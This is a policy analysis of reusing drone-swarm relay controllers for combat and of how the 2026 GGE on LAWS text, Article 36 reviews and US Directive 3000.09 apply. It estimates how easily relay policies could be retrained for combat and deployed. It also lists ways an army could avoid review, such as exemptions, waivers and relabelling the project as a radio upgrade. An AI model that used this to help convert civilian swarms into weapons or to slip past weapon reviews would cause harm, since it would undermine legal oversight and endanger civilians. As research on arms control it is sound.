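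Relay training doesn't teach a policy to recognise a target or aim at it. It also doesn't prepare the policy for an opponent that adapts, which may be the hardest difference to overcome. Phone users move around without looking for weaknesses in the drones' behaviour, but an opponent can learn a swarm's habits and exploit them, as the attackers in Deka and Sycara's simulated battle did with their decoy.

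Much of the research on transfer leaves out adversaries that adapt. Agarwal and colleagues left them to future work. Hidaoui and colleagues used battles in which the enemy soldiers follow fixed rules, and the radio jammer in the study by Persson and colleagues only moves back and forth within a set zone.

The shared skills also matter because a policy that can fly a swarm to any destination works the same regardless of who chose the destination or why. If a separate program makes that choice, the swarm's task can change without any change to the learned weights. In one outdoor test by Zhou and colleagues, the swarm detected a target, left one drone to watch it and continued searching with the others. Both rescuers and armies could use that behaviour. So a relay policy could fly the drones in a larger combat system, even though it is unlikely to become a combat policy by itself.

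### Controllers written by language models

Language models can now write or choose the software that directs a swarm. *GenSwarm* (2025) turns a user's instructions into control code for several robots, tests the code in simulation and loads it onto real machines. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns one plain-language instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. In *AeroWeaver* (2026), language models choose among existing drone skills and use records of earlier rewards to improve their choices, without training any weights.

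In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025) let a simulated swarm replace its own program during a mission. The swarm's 25 ground robots and 9 flying robots were programmed to move forward in a square formation but had no code for avoiding obstacles. When the ground robots got stuck, the robot acting as leader sent its sensor data to the language model DeepSeek R1 with a general request for better code. It then installed the code it got back and passed it on to the others.

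The swarm completed its mission in 17 of 20 trials. In the other three, the language model's new code solved the immediate problem but removed a mechanism that nobody had told the model to protect. The leader used that mechanism to detect stuck robots, and without it the swarm left some of its members behind.

These systems show a way to change a swarm's task without a training run, but they don't show that a language model can make a swarm fight well. DeepSeek R1 wrote simple obstacle-avoidance code, and *AeroWeaver* depends on existing skills. A language model could choose between moving, searching and tracking if the drones can already do all three, but it would still need a combat skill, either as trained weights or as code.

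Regulators therefore can't rely as much on training runs to detect when a swarm is given a new task. Instead of retraining the swarm, someone may write a new instruction and let a language model do the programming.

### What retraining costs

The need for computing power does very little to prevent someone from retraining a relay swarm for combat. Fan and colleagues' relay training took two million steps, or 56 hours of simulated flight, which a simulator running 1,000 steps per second would finish in 33 minutes. They give no separate figure for combat, which may need more steps, but Deka and Sycara trained their agents for battle on a laptop.

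The same training on real aircraft would cost far more. If a battery lasts 20 minutes, 56 hours of training would take each drone about 170 flights, and an untrained policy would crash many of the drones. Developers therefore train in simulation, where they can restart after a crash.

Designing the reward takes more skill. The relay reward has two terms, while the combat reward has six: bonuses for hitting an opponent and winning, and penalties for firing, missing, taking a hit and using up time. The designer has to choose a value for each term, and a poor choice can produce useless behaviour. Persson and colleagues had to make the reward for delivering their data package large enough to outweigh the penalty for moving, because otherwise every drone's best strategy would have been to stay still.

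Language models can take over part of this work too. *RF-Agent* (2026) presents a system in which a language model writes reward formulas and revises them based on training results. The system produced good rewards for a range of control tasks, but each revision requires more training, so the method takes a lot of time and computation. This is a minor obstacle for a network as small as the relay controller. Twenty complete training runs of two million steps would take about 11 hours on the simulator in the example above.

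A reasonable guess is that a skilled team with a working combat simulator could retrain a relay design in days or weeks, spending most of that time on the reward and on correcting unwanted behavior. A less experienced team would need longer, though published code would help. The need to retrain therefore delays a change of task but doesn't prevent it.

### From simulation to real aircraft

A policy that wins in a two-dimensional simulation may fail in real flight, where there is wind, sensors make errors and drones can collide in three dimensions. This gap between simulation and flight is a more serious obstacle than retraining, but for cooperative flight it has become much smaller. Zhou and colleagues flew one policy on 29-gram indoor quadrotors and on larger outdoor ones, including in woodland without GPS, and didn't retrain it for either.

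They handled the change in scale by dividing distances by a reference spacing between drones. If the spacing is 0.5 metres indoors and 3 metres outdoors, a neighbour 1 metre away indoors and one 6 metres away outdoors both have a scaled distance of 2, so the policy receives the same input. They scaled time in a similar way.

The real flights used at most 16 drones, compared with 100 in simulation. In the indoor race the drones reached only 2 metres per second, and the gap between them shrank almost to the 5 centimetres that counted as a collision. The controller also depends on position estimates and on communication between drones, and Zhou and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety if either gets much worse. An enemy would probably attack both the positioning and the communication. Controllers written by language models have been tested even less in flight. Zhu and colleagues used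 six real robots in one demonstration, and tethered the two flying ones to the ceiling.

Combat is also harder to simulate. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) models defenders protecting a valuable asset from an attacking swarm. In one simplified model, defenders that had almost certainly been destroyed kept their full influence on the attackers. The optimiser exploited this error and found plans in which these defenders continued to drive the attackers away, so the model greatly overestimated how well the defence would work. The paper used conventional optimisation, but reinforcement learning can exploit a simulator's mistakes in the same way.

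A developer can find errors in a relay simulator by flying the drones and measuring coverage. Finding errors in a combat simulator takes data from real fights or from trials that destroy aircraft, and few civilian groups have such data. However, an organisation that already operates a reliable relay swarm has solved most of the flying problems. The main remaining barriers to using the swarm in combat are that the organisation lacks weapons, suitable sensors and a combat simulator it can trust.

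## Would the international text count a multi-purpose swarm as an autonomous weapon?

A multi-purpose swarm would count as an autonomous weapon under the text once it carries weapons and can find and attack targets by itself, even if engineers first designed its software for relay work. An unarmed relay swarm would not count. The text is unclear about an armed swarm that has no combat software but could receive it by radio within minutes.

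Counting as an autonomous weapon doesn't make a swarm illegal. The description only determines which systems the text's other paragraphs apply to, and the text isn't binding.

### From the December draft to the September report

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 describes an autonomous weapon as at least one weapon joined with "technological components" into a working whole, which can identify, select and engage targets without an operator taking part in those steps. A weapon still fits the description even if a person has set the parameters of its targets or it is used in a way that kills nobody. The expert group calls this a "characterisation" rather than a definition because states expect to refine it later, and the draft leaves them free to change it or exclude some types of system.

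The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a new version of the text in June 2026. It described the technological components as "functionally integrated" (Lieber Institute, *Target Selection by Machines*, 2026). It also excluded a system when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September, listed by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026) as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The wording discussed here comes from the December draft and from UN transcripts of the group's last week, not from the adopted report, which may differ in detail. Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, which contain errors such as "Ms Stokkerla Roberts" for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, and the UN doesn't treat them as official records.

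On the afternoon of 4 September, before the group adopted the description that is now paragraph 25, the Chair put on record the understanding behind it. That statement matters most for a swarm that changes task. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing" and that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them in the paragraph. What the makers built a system to do, and what it mainly does, therefore don't affect whether it fits the description. Proposals to add such tests had come up in the talks, but the group hadn't adopted them.

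The Chair made this statement in a formal session hours before the adoption, and the transcript records no objection to it. The statement isn't part of paragraph 25, but if states ever turn the text into a treaty, lawyers could cite it as evidence of what the drafters meant.

### Capability or purpose

The Chair's statement describes a capability test. Some states had wanted a purpose test, based on what the makers designed the system to do. In the 31 August debate, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), China's delegate proposed describing autonomous weapons as systems designed to kill people and capable of doing so. India's delegate also preferred "designed to" but didn't insist, and distinguished it from "primarily designed to", a phrase in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons that had led to disputes.

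The protocol covers munitions designed primarily to set fires or burn people, and excludes those that burn only incidentally, such as smoke shells. White phosphorus can cause terrible burns, but an army that buys it to make smoke can argue that the protocol's limits don't apply. The Chair was wary of repeating such wording.

Switzerland's delegate warned that the phrase "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated design purpose. Ireland's delegate called the phrase another loophole, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session.

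The choice of test matters a great deal for reused software. Suppose an army takes an architecture published for relay work, trains it for combat and loads the resulting policy onto armed drones. Under a purpose test, the army could point out that the architecture came from communications research, and critics could answer that the army trained the policy for combat. Both would be right, and settling the argument would take records that the army has little reason to share. Under a capability test, the drones count whatever the software's history, because they carry weapons and can find and attack targets, so reusing an architecture opens no gap in the characterisation.

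A purpose test would work better than a test of present capability in one situation, where a manufacturer sells an armed swarm built to receive combat software later. The design documents would reveal the plan, so a purpose test could cover the swarm from the start, while a capability test would not cover it until the software arrived.

The states also disagreed about lethality. Russia wanted the description to cover only systems that engage a target "causing death to a person", while the United States and India proposed adding "with lethal force". Shooting down an uncrewed aircraft need not kill anyone, so Russia's wording could have excluded a swarm that attacks only other drones, like the one in the simulated air battle. Switzerland, Panama and others preferred to keep the existing compromise, which covers a lethal weapon even if someone uses it only to damage objects.

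This dispute matters less under the Chair's statement, which also applies "is capable of" to the manner of engagement. An armed swarm that could kill people would therefore count even if its only mission was to hunt drones. It is less clear whether a swarm that can only throw nets over other drones would count.

### Who chooses the target

The exclusion for specific targets caused the most detailed argument of the week. It was meant to leave out weapons that merely carry out a person's choice, such as a missile that a soldier fires at one particular tank. In the June version, it already applied to groups of targets as well as single ones, and in August the Chair suggested "specific group of targets" to make clear that the group also had to be specific. The ICRC's delegate feared that someone could read this as covering a whole category, such as tanks in general. Pakistan's delegate shared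 this objection, arguing that soldiers usually pick out groups by their characteristics, so the exclusion could remove exactly the weapons that had led states to start the talks.

According to the Chair's statement of 4 September, a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, and it selects which objects within that category to attack, it remains covered.

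A commander might order an armed swarm over the flooded valley to attack the five drones now circling the north ridge. The exclusion applies because those five are a specific group. If the commander instead orders the swarm to attack any hostile drone that enters the valley, it must find its own targets within a category, so it counts as an autonomous weapon.

The swarm could receive both orders on the same day and carry them out with the same weights. This is hard to reconcile with a capability test, because the swarm's abilities are the same under both orders. The Chair asked only that states read the provisions together and consistently. A sensible reading is that the swarm remains an autonomous weapon when states test it or review its legality, and that the exclusion applies only to attacks in which a person has chosen the specific targets. But the Chair didn't say this, and an army could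 argue that a swarm never counts as an autonomous weapon if a person always chooses its specific targets.

Brazil's delegate noted that a drone searching for a specific target may stay in the air for hours or days, and that the situation may change completely in that time. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also chose the time and circumstances of the attack. Switzerland, Ireland and several other states supported the idea, but the Chair's recorded understanding doesn't include this condition. If the five drones over the ridge land and five others replace them, an order given that morning is out of date, and a swarm that can't tell the two groups apart will in effect choose new targets.

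### Four swarms

The four swarms below differ in what they carry and what software they have. The answers are based on the wording of the drafts and the Chair's statement, and some are open to dispute.

| Swarm | Does it count? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, relay work only | No | Whether someone plans to crash the aircraft into targets |
| Unarmed, carrying data for armed drones | Possibly, as part of a larger system | How closely the relay and the weapons must work together |
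| Armed, with relay software only | No, if "capable" means capable now | Whether an ability that needs an update counts |
| Armed, with engagement software switched off | Almost certainly | Whether a lock can take the ability away |

An unarmed relay swarm clearly falls outside the description, which requires at least one weapon. A relay drone could crash into a person, as any drone could, but its policy doesn't select targets. The weapon requirement should also partly address a concern raised by India, whose delegate noted that the "technological components" in the description mostly have peaceful uses and asked for a paragraph to protect civilian research. As long as the text requires a weapon, developing a relay controller for phones falls outside it, even if the same layout could be trained for combat.

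A relay swarm that carries data for armed drones is harder to classify because the text doesn't require a weapon system's parts to be in one aircraft. Russia's delegate wanted the description to include systems whose weapons, target selection and command functions are in separate units. France's delegate thought it already included them. New Zealand's delegate considered the exact wording less important than whether the components work together to identify, select and engage targets.

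An unarmed drone can therefore be part of an autonomous weapon. Suppose a scout drone finds a vehicle, relay drones pass on its position, and an armed drone attacks it without anyone choosing that vehicle. The relay drones help the system engage its target, so they are probably part of the weapon. If they instead send video to a soldier who picks the vehicle and orders the strike, the system isn't autonomous in the relevant sense. If the relay drones carry ordinary phone traffic and the armed drones happen to use the same network, it would be hard to justify calling the relay drones part of a weapon.

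One rule of thumb is whether the armed drones could still find and attack targets if the relay drones left. In many swarms they could, but they would do it less well, like the simulated combat drones that had to fight without messages. The drafts set no threshold for how much a component must contribute to count as part of a weapon system. A relay operator could therefore become part of one without changing its software, just because different data started to pass through its drones.

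The armed swarm with only relay software shows the main weakness of the word "capable". If its weapons fire only when a person chooses a target and gives the order, the swarm is currently a remotely controlled weapon with autonomous navigation, because the relay policy can't aim.

An update could change that quickly without changing how the aircraft looks. A trained combat policy with 50,000 weights of 32 bits each would take up 1.6 million bits. A radio link as slow as the one between the simulated relay drones, at about 20 kilobits per second, would deliver it in about 80 seconds.

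Neither the December draft nor the Chair's statement settles whether a swarm counts as an autonomous weapon because of software it could run but isn't running. The best reading is that it should count if its operator already has the combat software and can install it in the field, but not if someone would still have to train that software. This follows the distinction between architecture reuse and a finished policy, since an operator can install a file of trained weights but a shared architecture provides nothing to install. Counting every ability that a swarm could ever gain through new software would cover almost any armed drone with a programmable computer, including those that pilots fly by remote control. If only the software running at the moment counted, an army could keep its combat policy on a laptop beside the launcher and deny that it had an autonomous weapon.

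The answer also changes if the weapons have an automatic trigger. If a fixed rule released a weapon whenever a drone detected a phone beneath it, the swarm would identify, select and engage targets without any change to its relay policy. Chile's delegate stressed that the description isn't restricted to systems with artificial intelligence, so a fixed rule counts as much as a trained policy. Such a weapon would certainly be autonomous, but it would be almost impossible to use lawfully because it couldn't distinguish a soldier's phone from a child's.

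Under a capability test, switching off the engagement software makes little difference, because the swarm can still use it if the commander can turn it on from a menu. Spending most of its time on other work doesn't exempt the swarm either. If a swarm relays phone calls for 99 hours out of 100, its operator could truthfully say that its primary function is communications, but the Chair's statement rules out that argument.

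A stronger lock might change the result. If the manufacturer encrypts the combat weights and keeps the key, the operator can't use them, so the operator's swarm is arguably not capable of autonomous attack. But the swarm is still capable if the operator's headquarters has the key, because only an internal rule then keeps the function off. The drafts don't distinguish between these arrangements. Future negotiators would need to, because manufacturers already sell many products with functions that buyers can unlock later with a payment or licence.

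### Limits on missions

Once a swarm counts as an autonomous weapon, the December draft's limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements would apply. These are among the measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. Another measure would limit operations to a defined perimeter and to military objects. In the August debate, Nigeria's delegate still listed limits on targets and operational parameters among the essential parts of the June version.

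All four limits apply to a mission, not to the software that carries it out. On Monday a commander might allow five armed drones to attack hostile drones over the valley for one hour, with at most five engagements. On Tuesday the same drones might have three hours to attack military vehicles along a ten-kilometre stretch of road, with at most two engagements. Every limit has changed, but the drones could be running the same model weights on both days.

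If engineers retrained the policy on Monday night, an order to repeat Monday's mission would impose the same limits on the new policy as on the old one. Mission limits are therefore fairly robust to software reuse, since they apply whether a policy began in relay work, came from a laboratory or changed last week. But they don't stop an army from retraining relay software for combat or copying the result to a thousand aircraft, and a commander can set looser limits for the next mission.

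The software must still be able to enforce the limits, and some are much easier to enforce than others. A timer can end the mission after an hour, and a satellite positioning receiver can keep the drones inside an area, provided nobody jams it. Both checks can run separately from the trained policy.

Limits on types of target are harder to meet. In the relay layout, the controller receives only an object's position, velocity and distance, so it can't tell a phone from a hostile aircraft by itself. Another component, such as a camera with recognition software, would have to remove forbidden targets from the list before it reached the controller. An army that reuses a relay controller would have to add that component, and a mistake in it would defeat the limit even if the controller worked perfectly.

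The number of engagements is hard to control in a decentralised swarm. If five drones may make five attacks between them, each drone needs a current count of the others' attacks, which it can't get if it loses contact. The safest solution is to allow each drone one attack, but then part of the swarm's allowance goes unused whenever a drone finds no target.

A limit of five attacks would allow a swarm of five drones to make five in total if the whole swarm is one weapon system, but 25 if each drone is a separate system with its own limit. The December draft allows a system to contain "one or more weapons", so the swarm could be treated as one system. But the limit includes no rule for counting, so a commander's order would have to supply one.

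### What the group cut

The September report is weaker than earlier versions. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law and removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The following week, according to the United Nations transcript, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed some of these changes at the last minute.

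On 3 September, the Chair explained why a paragraph in the December draft had been deleted. The paragraph required states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used in compliance with IHL. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it is treaty language. Changing it to "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had, so the Chair dropped the paragraph and left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia's delegate would also have liked the text to address transfers and diversion, which is when weapons end up with someone other than the intended recipient.

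The December draft didn't refer to predictability or the related terms. The June version did, and Nigeria's delegate counted those references among its essential provisions. On 3 September the Chair was still trying to keep a paragraph, apparently the same one, by explaining terms that some states didn't accept as established concepts in IHL. The references had been removed by the end of 4 September.

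For software that moves between tasks, the removal of design and development from the text matters most, because retraining is a form of development. The December draft applied its prohibitions and measures to the design, development and use of autonomous weapons. Engineers who retrained a relay layout for armed drones would have had to consider, while they wrote the reward and built the simulator, whether the swarm could keep to limits on targets and area. Without that clause, much more depends on the people who later use the weapon, although legal reviews can still examine how it was developed. Even the December clause covered only the development of autonomous weapons, so it wouldn't have applied to engineers who built a relay controller with no weapon in mind.

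Traceability would have been useful for reused software too. In engineering, it usually means that people can find out where a system's parts came from and why it behaved as it did. For a swarm controller, good records would show whether its weights came from relay training, combat training or one followed by the other. After an unlawful attack, investigators could check whether behaviour that was harmless in relay work, such as moving towards phones, had carried over into combat.

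Predictability matters because a trained policy can fail badly after a change as small as adding one robot to the team. A commander needs to know about such weaknesses before launching an armed swarm.

The practical loss is smaller than one might expect from the list of deletions, partly because no version of the text was binding. The Chair also told states the following week that the report still requires people to be able to understand an autonomous weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. An army that doesn't know how its retrained swarm will behave would struggle to meet that requirement. But the adopted text gives developers, who are best placed to find the problem early, much less guidance on how to meet it.

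### The November conference

The expert group's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in UNODA 2025), so whether the result would become a treaty was a separate decision. The September report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

A majority wanted to negotiate binding rules. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Halfway through the November conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After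 Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*. A proposal with a 2028 deadline had wider support.

But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over the last night. It began as a mandate to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the convention. The protocol then became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning, the draft still included a call for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and they were gone by half past three.

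The mandate that the conference adopted on 21 November asks states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". That instrument could still be either a binding protocol or a political document that creates no legal obligations, and a single member could block a binding protocol. The mandate places no limits on any weapon.

In September, Russia's delegate argued that existing law applies fully to these weapons, that there was no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. In November, its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations.

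The United States also opposes new binding rules, though it was more positive about the description. On 31 August its delegate said that agreeing on a description would be "a tremendous advance". Løvold holds the United States jointly responsible with Russia for weakening the November mandate, even though Russia raised the final objections. The account of who pressed for which change is less certain than the resulting wording, because Løvold plainly favours a treaty and much of the bargaining took place in private.

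Türkiye said on 4 September that it joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations. Its delegate stated that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one, and that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. A capability test depends on what a swarm's software can do, which other states would find difficult to check without access to that code and data.

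States could also revisit the capability test in the next round of talks. Paragraph 25 allows later changes and exclusions, and China and India have both argued for "designed to" instead of "is capable of". Any member could block either wording. Until states agree on a binding text, a government that retrains a relay swarm for combat will decide under its own rules whether it has built an autonomous weapon.

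## Does a change of task trigger a new national approval?

Retraining a relay swarm for combat should trigger a new approval in any state that reviews its weapons, but often only when someone proposes to arm the drones. Unarmed communications equipment faces no weapons review when an army buys it, and engineers can train a controller for combat in simulation before most review procedures begin. The written rules cover the armed swarm fairly well, but they often take effect late and depend on someone noticing that communications equipment has become a weapon.

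### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. "Means" covers weapons and closely related equipment, and "method" refers to how forces use them.

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, but the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye have not. The United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) recommends that all states, including those outside the protocol, conduct legal reviews of autonomous weapons, and it repeats Article 36's list of stages almost word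 for word. It also encourages states to voluntarily share their review practices. No outside body checks the reviews, and Article 36 doesn't require states to publish them.

A weapon is new if it is new to the state concerned. An army that buys a ten-year-old missile from an ally must review it, even if the ally has already done so. Modified weapons can count as new too.

Software for an unarmed relay swarm normally falls outside Article 36, because reviewers don't have to foresee every possible misuse. If the state plans from the start to put the software in a weapon, that is an expected use, so Article 36 applies.

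A trained combat policy not yet installed in a drone is harder to classify. Because Article 36 mentions study and development, the better reading is that a state must start its review when it pays someone to train drones to fight. But lawyers could reach only a preliminary view at that point, because without knowing the sensors and the warhead they couldn't judge whether the swarm could tell a soldier from a farmer or how large an explosion it would cause.

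The United Kingdom, which has joined the protocol, outlined its review process in *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016). Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre examine a weapon at several stages of its purchase. This suits a swarm better than a single check on delivery, because the lawyers have more than one chance to learn that its task has changed. But someone has to send them the project first, and a team buying phone relays has no obvious reason to do so.

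### When a modification needs a fresh review

The GGE on LAWS draft has a separate clause for weapons that change after their first review. Under it, states should review any modification of existing autonomous weapons that has a "significant impact" on how the weapons identify, select and engage targets, or on their anticipated effects.

The clause on first reviews, not this one, covers the first conversion of a relay swarm. An unarmed swarm isn't an existing autonomous weapon under the draft's characterisation, so the army converting it is developing or acquiring one. A first review is stricter because it has to examine the whole weapon, whereas a review of a modification might examine only the part that changed.

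The modification clause becomes important when the contractor keeps improving the swarm after it is armed. New recognition software for the camera affects how the swarm identifies targets. Even a larger battery could matter, because if it lets the drones search for three hours instead of one, they may reach places that the first reviewers never considered.

New weights are the hardest case, because engineers can't tell how a network's behaviour has changed by comparing them with the old ones. An update meant to save power might also make the drones attack earlier, so developers have to test it before anyone can decide whether it needs a legal review. The draft recommends testing and realistic simulation, but it doesn't link the tests to that decision.

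Behaviour can also change when the software stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues found that a policy may perform badly with even one extra robot, so an army that adds a sixth drone to an armed swarm of five has modified the weapon system, perhaps significantly. A sensible reviewer would approve a range of team sizes and ask for test results across that range.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has published much more detailed rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It is internal policy for the department's own organisations, so it applies to contractors only through the officials who hire them. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International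 Studies), described the 2012 version as requiring either an exemption or an "incredibly rigorous" senior review.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, and any system that isn't a weapon. It therefore doesn't cover the relay swarm over the flooded valley. The exclusion depends on what the aircraft carry, not on who designed the software, so it ends when somebody arms them.

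From then on, unless an exemption applies, a group of three senior officials must approve the swarm before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

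At the first approval, the officials verify that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that it keeps attacks within the intended time and area and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Lawyers must already have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the officials look for test results under realistic conditions, adequate training for operators, a full legal review, and monitoring that can detect changes in how the weapon is used.

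**Defensive weapons.** A converted relay swarm could qualify for an exemption from this senior review. The exemption covers weapons that defend deployed drones against equipment rather than people, while an operator supervises and can stop the attack. If the army armed five drones to protect its relay swarm from hostile uncrewed aircraft, the three officials wouldn't have to approve it, even though the task is close to the simulated battle in DroneCombat.

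The weapon would still need a legal review, and the department's purchasing rules should require a written record of why it is exempt. If a commander then sent the same five drones to hunt aircraft across the border, the exemption would no longer apply and the commander would need specific approval.

**Semi-autonomous weapons** are also exempt, provided they have no mode intended for autonomous attack. The directive defines them as weapons "intended" to engage only targets chosen by an operator, but it defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets by itself. A swarm with a finished combat policy could therefore meet both definitions if the army promises that a person will always choose the targets.

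Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its main example is the Altius, a drone made by the arms company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still decides whether to attack. A new order could let the drone make that decision without any change to its software.

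**New versions of approved weapons.** An approved autonomous weapon needs another senior review if a new version differs substantially in any of five respects:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended targets
- the environments in which it will operate
- the countermeasures that an enemy is likely to use

The difference must also take the new version outside the scope of what the officials approved.

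Retraining an approved swarm should count as changing its algorithms even if the architecture stays the same, because the weights determine what the drones do. A contractor could argue otherwise, but winning that argument would rarely settle whether the swarm needs a new approval, because a new task usually brings other changes. A swarm that switches from attacking drones to attacking trucks, for example, has new targets.

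How broadly the officials worded the first approval matters more. Retraining a swarm to attack trucks needs a new review if they approved only attacks on hostile drones, but it might not if they approved attacks on military aircraft and vehicles. Even then, the new version would have to go through testing. Armies therefore have a reason to ask for a broad approval at the start if they expect to retrain their swarms often.

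This rule doesn't cover relay drones that become weapons for the first time, because there is no approved weapon to compare them with. They still need the senior review, because it covers every autonomous weapon that hasn't already been through it, except the exempt kinds.

The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms to correct unintended behaviour. The same ability also makes it easier to give the swarm another task.

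The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has required the department to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, so a swarm could be in combat for four weeks before Congress learned of the waiver. The notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last.

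### The 2026 rewrite

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. Just Security reported that the update was still pending in late July, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, though the department may have replaced it without saying so.

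Annual reviews are a bigger change than they may seem because, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out, the policy has never had a fixed revision cycle. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the original directive to November 2012, so about ten years passed before the 2023 version replaced it. Yearly revision could help the rules keep up with software, but it could also remove a safeguard after a system is bought and before it is retrained the next year.

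The memorandum gives some idea of what the update might contain. It directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make customised or internally developed AI available for "multiple missions where possible". The second instruction encourages reusing software across tasks. But the memorandum also requires rigorous testing, and it calls for contracts or other means to stop any company from materially modifying an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government would then at least know when a contractor had retrained a relay swarm already in service.

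In a letter, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. He also asked how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking the soldiers they are supposed to help. That question is more pressing when a drone changes task, because relay training does not require it to distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

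### The commitment to "explicit, well-defined uses"

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "Reliable", commits the Pentagon to giving its AI capabilities "explicit, well-defined uses" and to testing them within those uses throughout their lives. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, contains the same phrase. The declaration isn't legally binding, and neither text creates an approval procedure.

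Unlike the senior review, this commitment applies to military AI in general, so it covers a relay swarm even before anyone arms it. The army might define the controller's use as positioning up to ten drones to carry phone signals, and test it for that. Combat is a different use, so the retrained policy needs its own definition and tests, even if the controller did well in the relay tests.

But the commitment allows a controller to have two uses. The Pentagon could list both relay work and air combat, test both, and comply. It could also choose a definition as vague as "swarm coordination", which would cover almost anything the drones might do, so the commitment would restrict very little.

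The principle still formally governs US practice. The 2023 directive repeats all five principles and applies them to AI in weapons, and the June memorandum doesn't withdraw them. The White House rescinded a different document, National Security Memorandum-25, and its associated guidance. However, the June memorandum defines reliability more loosely, as performing as required "under given conditions", with no mention of a defined use. Elsewhere it calls for AI that suits its "intended use", but the updated directive must be consistent with the memorandum and could adopt the looser wording.

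Other developments in 2026 suggest that the commitment is weakening. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that early in the year the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon can still define the uses itself, but the policy restricts what suppliers can forbid and so makes them less likely to define those uses narrowly.

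In October, Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described a congressional watchdog's findings on AI weapons and other projects, including target recognition. Officials said the projects didn't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The commitment to well-defined uses is probably best seen as a standard that officials can still cite but nobody reliably enforces.

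### One purchase, from radio relay to weapon

Suppose an army buys 20 relay drones as communications equipment after the flood. A year later, a contractor trains the same network layout for combat, and the army decides to arm the drones. The table shows where reviews should start under Article 36 and the US directive, and how the army could miss them.

| Step | What should start | How it could be missed |
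|---|---|---|
| The army buys the relay drones | Tests for the stated use, but no weapons review | The army already plans to arm them and doesn't say so |
| The contractor trains a combat policy in simulation | An early legal review, if the state ordered the work | The contractor pays for the work itself, or officials regard it as mere research |
| The army plans to add weapons, sensors and the new policy | A legal review and, in the US, the first senior approval | The project goes through as an upgrade to radio equipment |
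| Units receive the armed swarm | A full legal review and, in the US, the second senior approval | The army calls the swarm semi-autonomous or defensive, or obtains a waiver |
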